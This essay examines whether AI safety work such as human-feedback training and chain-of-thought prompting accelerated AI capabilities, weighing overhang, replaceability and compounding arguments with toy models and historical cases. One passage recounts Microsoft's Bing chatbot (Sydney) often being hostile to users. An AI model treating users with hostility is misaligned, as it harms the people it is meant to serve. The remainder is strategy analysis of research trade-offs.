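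The remaining reason was *overhang*, which is capability that existing AI systems could deliver but nobody is using. Christiano argued that without human feedback, people would underestimate their models for longer and then catch up abruptly. Low spending can create an overhang too. If companies already spend $10 billion on a training run when AI becomes powerful enough to transform the world, they have less room for a sudden increase than if they spend $1 billion. Christiano thought such effects would cancel most of what the world might gain from slowing AI down by avoiding human feedback.

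In a note added later, Christiano guessed at the size of the whole effect. He placed himself among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI in those years, but not among the top ten. He estimated that progress had gone a few tenths of a percent faster and that powerful AI might arrive a few days sooner. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days, but Christiano called them wild guesses.

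### Getting half the time back

The overhang argument implies that faster progress now means slower progress later. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists this among common views about slowing AI down. In a comment under Conjecture's post, Christiano estimated that if AI looked a year more advanced today, powerful AI might arrive half a year sooner. It wouldn't arrive a full year sooner because companies also have to make chips, raise money, train researchers and build products. Impressive models speed up this work, but by less than a year.

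Half of the lead therefore remains when powerful AI arrives, and people have six months less to prepare. In the speech field, by contrast, the architecture's lead disappeared completely when every other find kept its old date.

To argue that this might be acceptable, Christiano also needed the premise that time is worth more later, because safety researchers can learn more from systems that are close to being dangerous and governments take more interest in them. If a later year is worth twice as much as a year now, getting half a year back later makes up for losing a whole year now. If it is worth only one and a half times as much, a quarter of the loss remains. Christiano believed that faster progress had probably become harmful on balance around the time of GPT-3, though less harmful than it would seem to someone who ignored this effect.

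Later in 2023, Christiano made a similar guess about language-model agents, programs that let a model carry out a task step by step. If companies spent billions on larger models but only millions on agents, many easy improvements to agents would remain unmade until investment rose, and then someone would make them quickly. Speeding up agents by a day might therefore slow later progress by half a day. Christiano thought anything from zero to 0.9 of a day was reasonable.

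However, the time given back must average zero across all kinds of AI progress. If everything happened a day sooner, powerful AI would arrive a day sooner, and nobody would get any time back. So if progress in neglected areas gives time back, progress in some other areas must take time away. Christiano expected better and more plentiful chips to take time away.

This limits how widely people can use the argument, and some evidence suggests they have used it too widely. *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026) describes a "bottleneck of the gaps", in which safety researchers have defended speeding up algorithms, investment, public understanding of AI and the use of existing models, each time assuming that something else would hold progress back. If people speed up every input, nothing is left to hold it back.

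People usually expected a limited supply of chips to slow later progress and so make up for the time lost to an early advance. But companies have since put enormous sums into computing power, and five technology companies now invest more than the whole world does in oil and gas production. Some safety researchers also expect AI to accelerate software research without any more chips. Ngo doubts this, but points out that anyone who believes it can't also count on the chip supply to make up the lost time.

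Ngo's objection means that a person who expects to get time back should be able to name the obstacle that will slow progress later, but it doesn't show that Christiano was wrong about agents or human feedback. Another commenter under Conjecture's post set a stricter standard for closing an overhang. It must be almost certain that someone will close the overhang eventually, and closing it early must not attract more spending, give people insights they wouldn't otherwise have had, or remove the last barrier to dangerous AI. Conjecture doubts that anyone can separate closing an overhang from discovering new capabilities.

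### Whether small gains compound

Conjecture's best-known objection is that small gains compound. Its post includes a graph of exponential progress in which a slight early increase makes dangerous AI arrive years sooner.

Shah replied that the increase in the graph was not slight, because it equalled a third to a half of the time left. On an exponential curve, an early gain brings every later level forward only by the time the field would otherwise have taken to make that gain. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a 10% gain brings every later level about a month closer, whether that level is two years away or twenty.

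Conjecture answered with an example about money. If a discovery attracts $2 billion of investment and that sum grows by 20% a year, it will reach about $12 billion after ten years. But if all AI investment grows by 20% a year, the extra money remains the same share of the total. Investment stays ahead by the same amount of time, even though the difference in dollars grows.

This holds even if progress is faster than exponential, as long as the pace depends only on the level the field has reached. A field that jumps ahead skips the time it would have taken to reach the higher level, then goes through the same later stages at the same speed.

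An early advance can save more time than that only if it changes something besides the level of performance, for example by attracting money or companies that would otherwise have stayed out. This is why the argument about human feedback was largely about ChatGPT.

### ChatGPT and the money that followed

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued in an exchange with Christiano that human feedback was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Habryka thought ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, mostly because of human feedback.

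Christiano thought training on good sample conversations would have had much the same effect. On this view, ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy for anyone to talk to, and because people hadn't noticed how much language models had improved. They would have noticed soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. The right question was therefore how much money ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long, rather than how much it had attracted in total.

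Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it first appeared. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano found that plausible, and estimated that without the release powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks, partly because the new money seemed more likely to go directly into building very powerful AI. Habryka also worried that a race between Microsoft and Google would make regulation harder, a harm that an estimate in weeks doesn't include.

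Microsoft's Bing chatbot (Sydney) seemed to offer a test a few months later. It was often hostile to users, and Microsoft had apparently trained it without human feedback. Habryka took this as evidence that imitation learning was no substitute for it. Another commenter thought Microsoft had trained the chatbot badly.

Ngo also cites an OpenAI result in which people preferred the answers of a model trained with human feedback to those of a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. According to Ngo, OpenAI had trained the larger model on sample answers. The result suggests a large difference between the two training methods, but it may overstate that difference because the smaller model could have learned the particular tastes of the people who rated it.

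This evidence makes it hard to argue that human feedback mattered little to AI products, but we can infer much less from it about how long other researchers would have taken to develop the method.

### Other researchers with the same excuse

According to Habryka, Anthropic was the only other company that had built its own system for training on human feedback when ChatGPT came out, and much of its staff had come from OpenAI. Ngo describes a similar case at DeepMind, where Geoffrey Irving led work on a chatbot called Sparrow after moving from OpenAI's safety team. The "someone else" who would have done the work was often another safety researcher, who could also argue that someone else would have done it.

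Suppose three safety-minded groups are looking for the same improvement, each with a find rate of 0.5 a year, and the rest of the field has a combined find rate of 0.1. If one group stops, everyone else will find it in about 11 months on average. Each group can truthfully say that its own work makes less than a year's difference. But if all three stop for the same reason, the average wait is ten years.

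Conjecture makes the same point about small accelerations, which add up if every safety researcher dismisses them. If 50 researchers each brought powerful AI forward by four days, the total would be more than six months, though less if their work overlapped.

Christiano still thought that somebody would have developed the method. He thought John Schulman, whose team at OpenAI had built ChatGPT, would have done this or something equally good anyway. Habryka was unconvinced, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have listened to an argument against the work.

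The case for replaceability is stronger for chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a model to reason step by step. Christiano reports that several people discovered it independently within two months of GPT-3's release, and that OpenAI staff had discussed it before training GPT-3. Conjecture says the idea stayed within a small circle for a few years and that this slowed progress drastically. Christiano thought it had spread slowly because few people had access to GPT-3 and the technique didn't yet work very well.

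Independent discoveries are good evidence that others would have found an idea, but they don't show that the idea is unimportant. In 2023 Christiano questioned whether training models to use chain of thought had produced any significant gain. Such training has since produced significant gains in reasoning models, so even a short delay in finding the idea could have mattered if it had also delayed work on those models.

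### The average safety project

Human feedback may also be an unusual case. Another comment under Conjecture's post estimates the side effects of safety research as a whole by multiplying three numbers:

- A is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers, between 1% and 10%.
- B is how much they speed up AI compared with what they could do if they tried, about 10%.
- C is how much worse it is to speed up AI by a month than it is good to speed up safety research by a month, about 10 times.

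The product is between 1% and 10%, so the harm from side effects is small compared with the value of the safety work. The commenter's estimate was nearer 1%, because things other than research, such as better chips, also speed up AI. Avoiding every topic that might have side effects could easily do more damage. The commenter guessed that giving up 30% of possible topics would do at least two to four times as much damage as doing 30% less research.

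The result depends heavily on B. If safety researchers speed up AI as much as they would if they were trying to, the harm rises to between 10% and 100% of the value. The commenter acknowledged that many people in the field would choose a figure that high or higher.

This calculation doesn't involve a finite pool or replaceability. It is also an average, and side effects may vary greatly between projects. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a few records accounted for much of the progress. If safety research is similar, most projects have almost no effect on capabilities and a few have a very large one, so a low average is weak evidence about any project that already looks like an exception.

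### A danger point before the ceiling

All these estimates concern the date of powerful AI, which could arrive long before software reaches its limits. Suppose AI becomes dangerous once the field has made 50 finds in the pool of 100 improvements with a find rate of 0.1 a year. On the expected path, that takes 6.93 years, or 6.83 years if one find is made at the start. The danger then comes about 1.2 months sooner, although the field still ends up with 100 improvements.

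In this pool, an early find brings the plateau forward in only one history out of a hundred. It brings the danger forward much more often, whenever researchers would not otherwise have made that find before the 50th find. The table shows how the chance of this depends on where the danger begins.

| Finds at which danger begins | Histories in which it comes sooner | Average time lost in those histories |
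|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91 in 100 | 1.3 months |
| 50 | 51 in 100 | 2.4 months |
| 90 | 11 in 100 | 11 months |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 10 years |

The average over all histories is 1.2 months in every row. So even if an early find almost never changes the date of the plateau, it may still affect safety.

One early find brings the danger forward only slightly here, and by even less if research is speeding up. But the effects add up, and with constant effort, ten early finds at the start would bring it forward by just over a year.

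Replaceability can still greatly reduce the harm. If others would have found a particular improvement at a rate of 1 a year, the chance that they would still have missed it after 6.9 years is about 0.1%, so finding it early has almost no direct effect on when the danger begins. At a rate of 0.05 a year, the chance is about 71%. The effect depends on whether others would have found the improvement before the danger point, which can't be inferred from the height of the ceiling.

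### Whether technologies catch up after a pause

If faster progress now means slower progress later, then a technology that stops improving for a while should improve unusually fast afterwards. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for this pattern in several hundred graphs of technological progress. It sought cases where something outside the technology, such as a war or a ban, interrupted a clear trend, and better inputs then let the technology catch up.

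The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and didn't properly resume until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft, and once private buyers could get them, jet-powered cars broke the record repeatedly within two years, but speeds didn't quite return to the earlier trend, and another pause followed. Few people put much money into the record, so there may have been more room to catch up than there would be with an important technology.

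Fibre-optic cables did return to their trend after a pause, but the cause was internal to the technology. The next generation needed three changes at once, so it arrived late and brought a larger improvement. Particle accelerators also alternated between slow and fast progress as old designs ran out and new ones replaced them. There was no good data on production costs for alcohol, which the United States banned from 1920 to 1933. People drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

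In a LessWrong discussion that shares the study's title, *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, a participant mentions the US navy between the world wars as another possible case. The navies of the other great powers didn't follow the same pattern.

AI Impacts concludes that catching up after a pause is at least uncommon, and suggests several reasons. Temporary bans tend to last or to leave stricter rules behind. Investors and skilled people move to other fields. Progress in inputs such as AI chips may also slow, since a pause would remove much of the demand for them.

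This is evidence against treating rapid catch-up as the normal result of a pause, but it is weaker evidence about a delay to a single idea. The reasons AI Impacts gives for slow recovery mostly don't apply in that case. If OpenAI had never worked on human feedback, companies would have kept buying chips and hiring researchers, and they could have adopted the method quickly once somebody developed it.

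A researcher at AI Impacts described a more direct test in the comments under Conjecture's post. The group had looked at whether large advances in AI and other technologies slowed later progress, and the advances seemed to have no effect on the later percentage rate of progress. In that case, the lead from a large advance would last, and no later slowdown would make up for the lost time. But the work was unpublished and used limited data and no rigorous statistics.

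The researcher's best guess was that advances come from a finite pool and aren't replaced once found. The group didn't test that model because it was studying technologies whose progress wasn't slowing down. So the test most relevant to "faster now, slower later" didn't cover the version of the claim in which improvements run out.

### Questions to ask about a particular improvement

A researcher who wants to discount the cost of an early find needs answers about that particular find:

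- Who else was looking for it? If they were mostly safety researchers, would they have continued after hearing the same arguments for stopping? Several independent discoveries are better evidence than a general belief that the idea was obvious.
- Would others have found it before AI reached the level that causes concern? A wait of two years makes little difference if that level is twenty years away, but a great deal if it is three years away.
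- Can anyone use it yet? Some improvements help only large models, so an early find may have no effect for years. The safety benefits may also have to wait. Christiano acknowledged that most follow-up work on human feedback didn't work well with GPT-3, and that researchers could have waited for stronger models.
- Will it attract money or competitors, or start other lines of research? If so, its effect could be much larger than the time others would have taken to find it.
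- What is supposed to slow progress later, and is anybody working to remove that obstacle?
- Does the safety benefit depend on publishing it? Ngo reports that a researcher known as Janus knew about chain-of-thought prompting more than a year before it became common, and apparently didn't publicise it widely because of the risk of speeding up AI.
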